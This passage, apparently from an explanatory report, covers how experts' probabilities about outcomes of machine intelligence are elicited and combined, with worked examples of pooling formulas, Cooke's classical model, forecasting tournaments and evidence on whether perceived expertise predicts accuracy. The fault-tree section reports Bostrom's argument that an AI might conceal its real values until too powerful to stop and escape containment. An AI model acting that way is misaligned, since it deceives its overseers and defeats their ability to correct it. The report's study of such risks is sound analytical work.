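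For comparison, the panel also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. McCaslin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative. Among questions with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.10.

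The ninefold figure depends on very few people, since only seven of the eight rated most of the popular questions. Their judgements of the 2030 questions were also unstable, with almost no correlation between scores from the one-minute answers and scores from the longer answers two months later. For the panel member whose longer answers gave 25%, the one-minute answers had given 1.8%. Scores for the later dates were much steadier. The result is a promising sign that interviews can produce better questions, but the size of the gain could easily differ with another panel.

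McCaslin and colleagues analysed experts and superforecasters separately. The superforecasters' mean probability of extinction was 0.25%, against about 17% for 11 experts who rated some of the same questions. The groups also found different questions informative. A question about whether aligned AGI would still not exist in 2070 scored nearly 15% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. Because the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were sceptical, the team could not tell whether the difference came from forecasting skill, professional training or prior opinion.

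### An estimate for emulation, inside a score

One of the popular questions was the Metaculus question about whether emulation will come first. To rate it, panel members had to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 if it did. Of all the later work, this comes closest to the 2011 question, although extinction is much narrower than the absence of a good outcome.

The question scored 0.23%, which put it 15th of 23. Emulation is so unlikely to come first that the question would score low even if the panel thought the pathway made a large difference to the risk. For example, a forecaster might start with a 0.25% chance of extinction and, like Metaculus, give emulation a 1.3% chance of coming first. By the formula above, the question would score about 0.19% if this forecaster thought emulation would remove the risk entirely, and about 0.25% if they thought it would triple the risk. The score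 helps people decide which events to watch for, but to decide which pathway to prefer, they need the conditional estimates used to calculate it.

### What is still missing

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, ran workshops on brain emulation between 2023 and 2025. No known publication from the workshops gives the chance of a good outcome for each pathway, though they would have been a natural place to repeat the 2011 exercise. The table shows which parts of the question the other studies cover.

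| | Which pathway | How good the outcome | Outcome for a given pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Approaches that would contribute most | Probabilities for five outcomes | None |
| Grace and colleagues | Not covered | Probabilities from extremely good to extremely bad | None |
| Caviola and Saad | Type of the first digital mind | Rating of digital minds' welfare | Machine learning only |
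| Metaculus | Whether emulation comes first | Not covered | None |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Whether emulation comes first | Extinction by 2100 | Emulation, as an input to a score |

Combining surveys, for example by taking the order of arrival from Metaculus and the outcomes from AI Impacts, can't fill the gap. If emulation has a 1.3% chance of coming first, then changing its chance of a good outcome from 0% to 100% moves the overall chance of a good outcome by only 1.3 percentage points. A respondent's answer to a general question would therefore be almost the same whether they thought emulation perfectly safe or certain to end in disaster.

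## How does averaging by expertise work?

To combine several people's probabilities into one figure, organisers need an averaging formula and a weight for each person, which sets how much that person's answer counts. Either choice can change the result a good deal even when nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose Ana, Luis and Mei estimate the chance of a good outcome if de novo AI comes first at 10%, 30% and 70% respectively. Someone rates their expertise, giving Ana 5 points, Luis 3 and Mei 2. Dividing each score by the total of 10 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

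### Two formulas

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. The organisers multiply each probability *p* by that person's weight *w* and add the results:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

Ana contributes 5 percentage points, Luis 9 and Mei 14, so the pooled estimate is 28%. With equal weights, it would be about 37%.

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so Ana's 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The organisers take the logarithm of each person's odds, average the logarithms using the weights, and convert the result back to a probability:

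log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *w*₁ log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] + … + *w*ₙ log[*p*ₙ / (1 − *p*ₙ)].

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37% | 32% |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 28% | 23% |

The weights lower both pools because Ana has the highest rating and is the most pessimistic. Weighting substantially changes the average only when people with high ratings tend to give different answers from the rest, and the organisers then have to ask why.

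The linear pool makes sense when one of the three has the right probability but nobody knows which. If there is a 50% chance that Ana is right, a 30% chance that Luis is and a 20% chance that Mei is, the overall chance of a good outcome is 28%. The logarithmic pool has a different justification. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one can interpret it as averaging the evidence behind people's estimates. On this view, someone who gives a probability close to 0% or 100% is claiming very strong evidence, so the pooled estimate moves a long way towards theirs. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, while the linear pool is about 25%.

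The organisers should therefore be more careful about extreme answers if they use the logarithmic pool. If Ana said 0.1% instead of 10%, the weighted linear pool would fall from 28% to 23%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 23% to about 3%. If she said 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever Luis and Mei said.

The formulas also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three agree that an experimental result is twice as likely if de novo AI will turn out well as if it won't. Each of them doubles their odds, which takes Ana to 18%, Luis to 46% and Mei to 82%. The linear pool of these new estimates is 39%, but pooling first and then doubling the odds of the pooled 28% would give 44%. The logarithmic pool gives 38% in either order.

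The linear pool has the advantage when organisers divide up the outcomes differently. Suppose the questionnaire splits everything short of a good outcome into "mediocre" and "catastrophic". Ana gives these 85% and 5%, Luis gives 35% to each, and Mei gives them 10% and 20%. Their estimates for a good outcome haven't changed, so the linear pool for it is still 28%. But the logarithmic pool, extended to three outcomes in the usual way, rises from 23% to 27%. This is a problem for estimates about machine intelligence, because some surveys have asked about a single favourable result and others, such as Müller and Bostrom's, about five grades of outcome.

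Neither formula adds up separate pieces of evidence. If two doctors both start at 50% for a diagnosis, and each reaches 70% after a different, independent test, someone who saw both tests should be about 84% sure. Either formula would give 70%, because an average can't be higher than the highest estimate in it. Averaging makes more sense when people have mostly seen the same evidence and judged it differently.

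Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, conclude that no single process is best in all circumstances. Organisers can also let people discuss the question until they agree on a figure, or combine discussion with a formula.

### Where the weights come from

Equal weighting gives each of *n* people a weight of 1/*n*, and everyone the organisers didn't invite a weight of zero.

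With self-rated weights, each person rates how much they know about the question. These ratings are easy to collect, and people know better than anyone else what they have read and worked on. But they may use the scale differently, so a cautious specialist might choose 6 where a confident newcomer chooses 8.

With peer-rated weights, panel members rate one another's expertise. This reduces the effect of any one person's vanity, but the ratings reflect reputation within the panel. If most members share an opinion and think well of people who hold it, the weights will push the average further towards that opinion.

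Self-ratings and peer ratings both measure perceived expertise, which the 2011 workshop used to weight estimates. Performance-based weights depend instead on how well each person answers test questions.

Ratings also need a rule that turns them into weights, and there's no natural one. In the example, the weights were directly proportional to the 5, 3 and 2 points, so Ana's answer counted two and a half times as much as Mei's. The rater believes that Ana knows more than Mei, but that doesn't justify this exact ratio. If the organisers thought the best-informed person should count for much more, they might square the points first, and the linear pool would drop from 28% to 21%. If the rater had used a scale that started five points higher and given 10, 8 and 7 for the same impressions, the pool would be 33%.

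A less common method infers expertise from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. In abstracts published by DIMACS (2011), a research centre at Rutgers University, the cognitive scientist William Batchelder describes models that estimate both the shared answer to each question and each person's expertise, without an answer key. That might make them useful for questions about the far future, but they rely on the group having shared knowledge. If everyone shares a mistaken belief, the models could rate the people who hold it most consistently as the best experts.

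### How many opinions are left

Unequal weights reduce the number of opinions that effectively contribute to the average. A common measure is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective number = 1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²).

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives 3 when three people are weighted equally. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. If everyone's errors were independent and of the same typical size, the weighted average would be about as precise as an equal average of 2.6 people.

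The loss is small here, but it grows quickly if one person has most of the weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is about 1.5. The linear pool would then be 18% if Ana held the large weight and 60% if Mei did, so the result would depend mostly on which of them the organisers preferred. Even in a panel of 20, the effective number is less than 4 if one person has half the weight and the others share the rest equally.

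A low effective number of participants isn't a fault if the person with the most weight is much more accurate than everyone else. But readers who see only the actual number of participants will overestimate how many opinions substantially affected the average.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the decision theorist Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes each step of the model and the mistakes people make when using it.

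The organisers start by writing test questions, or seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. The best ones ask for predictions about the subject itself that the organisers can soon check, such as childhood vaccination rates a month before the only official report on them appears. Each expert answers with three numbers: a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value they think it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

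The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers count the share of true answers that fell into each bin and measure how far these shares, *s*, are from the intended ones, *p*. With *N* questions, the measure is

*T* = 2*N* [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)].

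The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck. It is a p-value, so higher is better. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four bins contain one, four, four and one of the true answers. An expert whose bins contain three, two, two and three scores far lower, because six of the ten true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only about one should have.

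Calibration alone would reward people who give very wide ranges, so the organisers also calculate an information score. For each question, they take the range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. An expert scores higher the more their probabilities differ from an even spread over that range. If the extended range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, while one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

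The organisers multiply each expert's two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get a weight of zero, and the others get weights proportional to that product. The organisers try different cut-offs, score the combined answer from each as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the best score. They then combine the experts' answers in a linear pool, which is a weighted average.

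Suppose Ana, Luis and Mei took such a test and the cut-off was 0.05. These scores are invented.

| | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Luis | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Mei | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Ana gave narrow ranges that often missed the truth, so she falls below the cut-off and gets no weight. The linear pool becomes 52%, compared with 28% using the expertise ratings. Lowering the cut-off to zero would change little, because the product of her calibration and information scores is so small. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, since calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in studies before 2006.

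An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the ranges. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which only two experts received any weight. Removing one of the experts with no weight would have lowered the calibration score of the combined answer from 0.7 to 0.3.

The organisers usually tune the cut-off on the same test questions they use to score the experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cautions that a combination's score on those questions may not show how well its weights would work on other questions.

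### Test questions for machine intelligence

Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that the lack of data that leads organisations to consult experts also makes the experts' accuracy hard to measure. The classical model addresses this by testing people on related questions. An organiser studying food poisoning or ice sheets can find questions very similar to the ones that matter, but there are none that similar for the long-run outcome of machine intelligence.

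The nearest available questions are about AI and neuroscience over the next year or two, such as how well the best AI system will do on a certain test next June, or how large a piece of brain researchers will have mapped by then. Participants' answers would show who follows these fields closely and who knows the limits of their own knowledge, but not who can judge whether a world with superintelligence would go well. That outcome also depends on politics, human values and machines nobody has built. Questions about the effects of earlier technologies are closer in subject, but a well-read participant may already know the answers.

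Judging expertise is harder across three pathways because a neuroscientist might do well on brain mapping and badly on machine learning. When a subject has several branches, Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the questions across them, or using separate panels if resources allow. They add that much is still unknown about how well experts can apply their knowledge to a neighbouring field.

Cooke's model is also hard to apply here because it is normally used for quantities on a continuous scale, such as the number of infections in a year, while the 2011 question asked for the probability of a single event. A version for such probabilities exists, but it has rarely been used and needs many more test questions. Organisers could test people on quantities and then apply the weights to their probabilities, as in the example with Ana, Luis and Mei. But Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that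 skill at one task carries over to another, so they want test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones.

A long list of test questions may contain less information than it seems to if the answers share a common cause, a problem Calleo (2026) examines in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For example, if the list had twenty questions about AI test results next June and one company made an unexpected breakthrough, most of the answers could be higher than anyone predicted. A well-calibrated person would then seem to have made many mistakes when they had missed only one event.

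The usual calibration score treats the questions as independent, so it doesn't allow for connections between them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies on political violence, conflict, and oil markets and growth, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones, although the scores of individual experts depended on how he modelled the connections. He also reanalysed 45 published studies as if their questions were moderately connected. In 29% to 44% of those studies, more than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts.

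### When a better judge should count for more

Giving more weight to more accurate estimators can reduce the error of an average. Suppose Ana and Mei estimate a quantity, their errors are independent, and neither leans consistently high or low. Ana's estimates are typically off by 10 points and Mei's by 20. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these errors, which gives Ana 0.8 and Mei 0.2. The weighted average would typically be off by about 9 points. An equal average would be off by about 11, which is worse than using Ana's estimate alone.

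This assumes that the organisers know how accurate each person is. If they mixed up the two and gave Mei the weight of 0.8, the typical error would be about 16 points. Compared with equal weights, the right weights reduce the typical error by about 2 points here, and the wrong ones increase it by about 5. Someone who is unsure which of the two is more accurate should therefore stay closer to equal weights, even if they think it is probably Ana. We need evidence from scored forecasts to judge whether real ratings identify the more accurate people well enough to be worth using.

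Short performance tests have the same weakness. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts whose answers to ten questions were identical except for four middle values, which one expert got exactly right. A true answer equal to the middle value counts as falling in the lower bin, so this expert had six true answers in one central bin and two in the other. This expert's calibration score was 0.39, while the other's was 0.83. If their information scores were equal, the expert with four exact middle values would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

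Hanea and Nane conclude that organisers shouldn't take fine differences between calibration scores seriously, but the formula for the weights uses the exact scores. They also argue for at least 15 test questions in a study of moderate size, rather than the eight to ten originally advised.

A different problem arises when everyone on a panel does badly, which isn't rare. Of the 322 experts in the studies before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. If all the scores are tiny but one is a thousand times larger than the next, that expert gets nearly all the weight despite being poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane think, based on experience since 1991, that equal weights are much better in that case.

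### Errors that people share

The average of many people's estimates is more accurate than most of the individual estimates because their errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone makes in the same direction, however many people take part.

If *n* people have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their equally weighted average is as precise as that of *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the three people in the example are equivalent to 1.5 independent people, and a hundred would be equivalent to just under 2. Weighting the three people 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would lower their number to about 1.4, so the correlation reduces precision much more than the weighting does. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived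 limits of this kind for a more general model.

Experts on real panels do share errors. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) looked at panels that had answered test questions and recorded whether each expert's middle value was above or below the truth. In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident, the average correlation between experts was about 0.55. All eight were too low on eight of the 23 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on less than one question, given how often each expert was too low overall. By the formula above, the eight were worth fewer than two independent experts, but this is only a rough guide because Kallen and Cooke recorded the direction of the errors and not their size.

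The correlation was lower, about 0.32, in a panel of five investment managers who predicted office rents. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in about half of the panels they tested, which they thought might be fewer than many people would have expected. Most of the panels that looked independent had few test questions, so some may have had shared errors that there was too little data to detect.

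Correlation also complicates the choice of weights. If Ana and Luis learned the subject from the same teacher and read the same books, giving both high weights counts much of the same evidence twice. A less accurate person who makes different mistakes could improve the average more. Hanea and Nane describe a defence panel in which three experts all got the best calibration score possible with 13 questions, yet their combined answer scored worse than any of them alone. Removing one particular expert brought the score back up. Hanea and Nane suspect correlation between the experts was the reason, but don't yet know what kind of correlation has this effect.

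Weighting estimates by perceived expertise does little to correct errors the experts share. People often gain a reputation in a field by mastering the arguments its leading members already accept, so the experts with the highest ratings may also have the most similar views.

### Keeping the estimates apart

Better weights can't help if Ana and Mei mean different things by a good outcome. Even when people agree on what the question means, it can be more useful to find out where they disagree than to average their answers. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) does this for Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's arguments in print. Its model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must all occur for a failure. Superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if people fail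 to contain it, people fail to give it safe goals, and it fails to develop safe goals of its own. The model has three further conditions, whose probabilities Baum and colleagues set to 100% for simplicity.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about each event. Bostrom argues that an AI might hide its real values until it is too powerful to stop, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them before it learns to deceive people. Bostrom also considers it harder than Goertzel does to give an AI human values. He expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on similar values. Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities themselves and chose the weights according to how convincing they found each argument.

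| | From Bostrom's position | From Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Catastrophe (product of the three) | 51% | 10% | |

The chance of a catastrophe is about 25% with these weights and about 26% with equal weights. Baum and colleagues present the figures mainly as an illustration. They have little confidence in them and think 25% is probably too high, because such an AI might never be created. They also note that both men could be wrong.

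Baum and colleagues still average, but they weight arguments, whereas the 2011 workshop weighted people, so readers can check the reasons. They gave Bostrom's view of containment a weight of 10%, partly because AI in 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Someone who thinks this has changed can alter that weight and leave the others alone, which a general rating of Bostrom's expertise wouldn't allow.

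The result also depends on the stage at which one averages. The equally weighted average of the two final figures, 51% and 10%, is about 31%. Averaging the estimates for each event first gives 26%, because this allows for the possibility that Bostrom is right about one event and Goertzel about another.

Baum and colleagues suggest that future research should look at when weighted averaging is inappropriate. Their example of a practical decision, how strictly to confine an AI, could be such a case. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but an AI cut off from people may find it harder to learn human values. Suppose, using invented figures, that strict confinement lowered the chance that containment fails by 8 percentage points and raised the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals by 10 points. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 51.3% to 49.4% on Bostrom's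 position and rise from 10% to 10.5% on Goertzel's. The equally weighted estimate would fall from 25.9% to 25.6%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the two positions lead to opposite advice.

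## Are people who are seen as experts better forecasters?

The 2011 workshop weighted estimates by perceived expertise, which improves an average only if the people who seem most expert also give more accurate probabilities. Researchers have tested this with questions whose answers they knew, and have found at most a weak connection between reputation and accuracy.

### Reputation and accuracy

The most direct test is in *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), which describes six workshops held in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 for 123 people in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Each group had 13 to 25 members, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, members privately rated themselves and everyone else in their group from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the workshop's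 topic. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

Self-ratings and peer ratings of expertise largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.85. Members with more years of experience also got higher ratings from their peers. In a real elicitation, weights based on self-ratings would therefore have been similar to weights based on peer ratings. This agreement doesn't show that either rating was accurate, because in some workshops most members were strangers and everyone relied on the same short introductions.

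Members then answered five to ten factual questions, and Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth. Next, members saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences, and gave a second private answer. The table gives the correlation between status and accuracy in each round. A positive number means that people with higher status were more accurate (the published figures have the opposite sign because they measure error).

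| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But the workshops were small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. Most of the correlations are positive, and their average, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. At face value, status would then account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because luck strongly affects scores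 on so few questions. It would still be a weak basis for counting one person's answer two and a half times as much as another's, as the ratings of Ana and Mei did in the earlier example.

Discussion improved accuracy more than status did. Average accuracy rose in all six workshops, although nobody learned the right answers between rounds. In the frog workshop, several of the most experienced members improved greatly once the group clarified the questions and compared reasons, which is why the correlation there changed sign. Experienced people may have knowledge they can't use until they understand exactly what the organisers are asking.

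Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its highest-rated member. But they used that member's answers from before the discussion, so part of the group's advantage comes from the discussion. In the risk analysis workshop, the highest-rated person was the second most accurate and slightly beat the average.

Other studies have given similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes an exercise in which 76 people made estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. People with the title of professor or doctor were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who had given expert advice on the reef before. However, people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* summarises a study by the economists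 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope in which academics predicted the results of an experiment on the border of economics and psychology. Full professors did no better than PhD students, and people with many citations did no better than people with few. As a group, the academics were better than non-experts at guessing the exact result of each condition, but not at ranking the conditions.

These studies suggest that people with some expertise forecast better than people with none, but that higher rank among experts adds little accuracy. The 2011 workshop's weights depended on differences in rank, since everyone there had some interest in the subject.

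### Do tested experts do better?

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their scores on test questions rather than by their reputation. The scores are useful only if experts who do well on those questions also do well on others.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model out of sample, on questions that played no part in setting the weights. He removed one test question at a time from a study, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance-based weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

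Cooke replied in *Response to discussants* (2008) that this test is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke explain the bias with a coin example in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). One expert says the coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. If ten tosses give five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, and an equal average gives heads a 50% chance. If the tester leaves out one of the tails, the first expert fits the remaining tosses better and gets four times the other's weight. The weighted average then gives heads a 68% chance, and the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so whichever toss the tester leaves out, the weighted average gives its actual result a 32% chance, compared with 50% under equal weights.

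Cooke preferred to split a study's questions in half, set the weights on one half and test them on the other. Thirteen older studies had enough questions for this, which gave 26 comparisons. Performance-based weights did better in 20. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 1 in 200. (Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, but that is the chance of 21 or more.) Even the corrected figure slightly overstates the evidence for performance-based weights, because each pair of comparisons used the same experts.

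Later researchers disagreed as well. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance-based weights across 28 studies but later found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's values differ widely from the standard software's.

Colson and Cooke tested performance-based weights on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance-based weights did better on average than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, or in 23 when Colson and Cooke included splits of every size. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier used the same approach on 62 studies and found that performance-based weights did better in 45. Equal weights therefore did at least as well in between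 a fifth and a third of the studies, and nobody has found a feature of a study's design that predicts which ones. The numbers of experts and test questions, for instance, were unrelated to the size of the advantage from performance-based weights.

On questions that weren't used to set the weights, performance-based weights produced combined answers that were less well calibrated than those from equal weights. They still scored higher overall because their ranges were about twice as informative by the model's measure, and the final score multiplies calibration by information. An engineer who needs a usable range for the height of a flood may gladly accept somewhat worse calibration in return for a more informative range. The 2011 question about machine intelligence asked for a single probability, so there was no range to narrow. A more informative answer to such a question would be closer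 to 0% or 100%, which is an improvement only if it is closer to the correct one.

In Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Performance-based weights had only a small advantage when even the best expert on the panel wasn't reasonably calibrated. Cooke invented the method and helped write its most favourable reviews, but Eggstaff and colleagues reached a similar result. On balance, the evidence supports weighting experts by their test performance when the questions are close to the test questions. These studies didn't use weights based on reputation, so they don't support them.

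### Why expertise may not transfer

A person can be excellent at one part of a problem and ordinary at the rest. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a main finding of expertise research is that superior performance in one area transfers very little to others. For example, a chess player's skill at escaping checkmate doesn't help in detecting fraud. They add that people need immediate, accurate feedback to develop expertise at all.

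Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. An AI researcher who tries a new training method may learn within weeks whether it worked, and a neuroscientist can compare a simulated nerve cell with a real one. Nobody has had feedback on whether a society handled human-level machine intelligence well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit such questions, partly because feedback is slow and partly because it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes.

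A single rating of expertise mixes different skills, as the estimate for whole brain emulation (WBE) shows. A neuroscientist might know something about whether a copied brain would keep the original's motives, an AI researcher about how soon a more powerful AI would follow, and a political scientist about who would control the emulations.

Suppose a good outcome requires only that emulations keep their human motives and that people then avoid fighting over who controls them.

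| | Emulations keep their motives | People avoid a struggle if they do | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientist | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Political scientist | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Each in their own field | 90% | 60% | 54% |

If each of them is right about their own subject, the chance of a good outcome is 54%, but no weighted average of their final answers can be higher than 24%. The problem is that each has guessed badly about the other's field, so arguing about which of them deserves the higher rating won't solve it. Asking about the parts separately, as Baum and colleagues did for Bostrom and Goertzel, lets an organiser give each person weight on the parts they know about, though it doesn't help with parts that nobody understands.

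### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of subject experts with proven forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part answered 172 questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some about the next few years and some about 2100. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

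The median AI expert ended at a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, while the median superforecaster ended at 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every potential cause of extinction in the tournament, but the gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

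As in the digital minds survey, a weighted average would depend on which group the organisers favoured. If AI experts had three times the weight of superforecasters, the weighted average of the two medians for catastrophe would be about 9.5%. With the weights reversed, it would be 4.6%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An educated sample of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

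The two groups had similar totals but made different mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
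|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

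The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Much of this pattern could therefore come from each group's general belief about how quickly new technology arrives, without either group being better at judging which of the two would advance faster. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules.

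The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The medians were not weighted by expertise.

The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results give no reason to expect that giving more weight to the most accurate participants would raise or lower the group's estimate of existential risk. This is limited evidence, because 38 questions over about three years may be too few to separate skill from luck, and even skilled short-run forecasters may have no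 special insight into 2100.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't really absorbed the arguments about AI, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 by having 22 people with opposing views work together.

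They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The team expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Some of the recommendations for this group came from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

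The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of catastrophe | At the start | At the end |
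|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Little of even the small change in the second row came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and people were beginning to discuss regulation. One of the six said they now better understood how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose.

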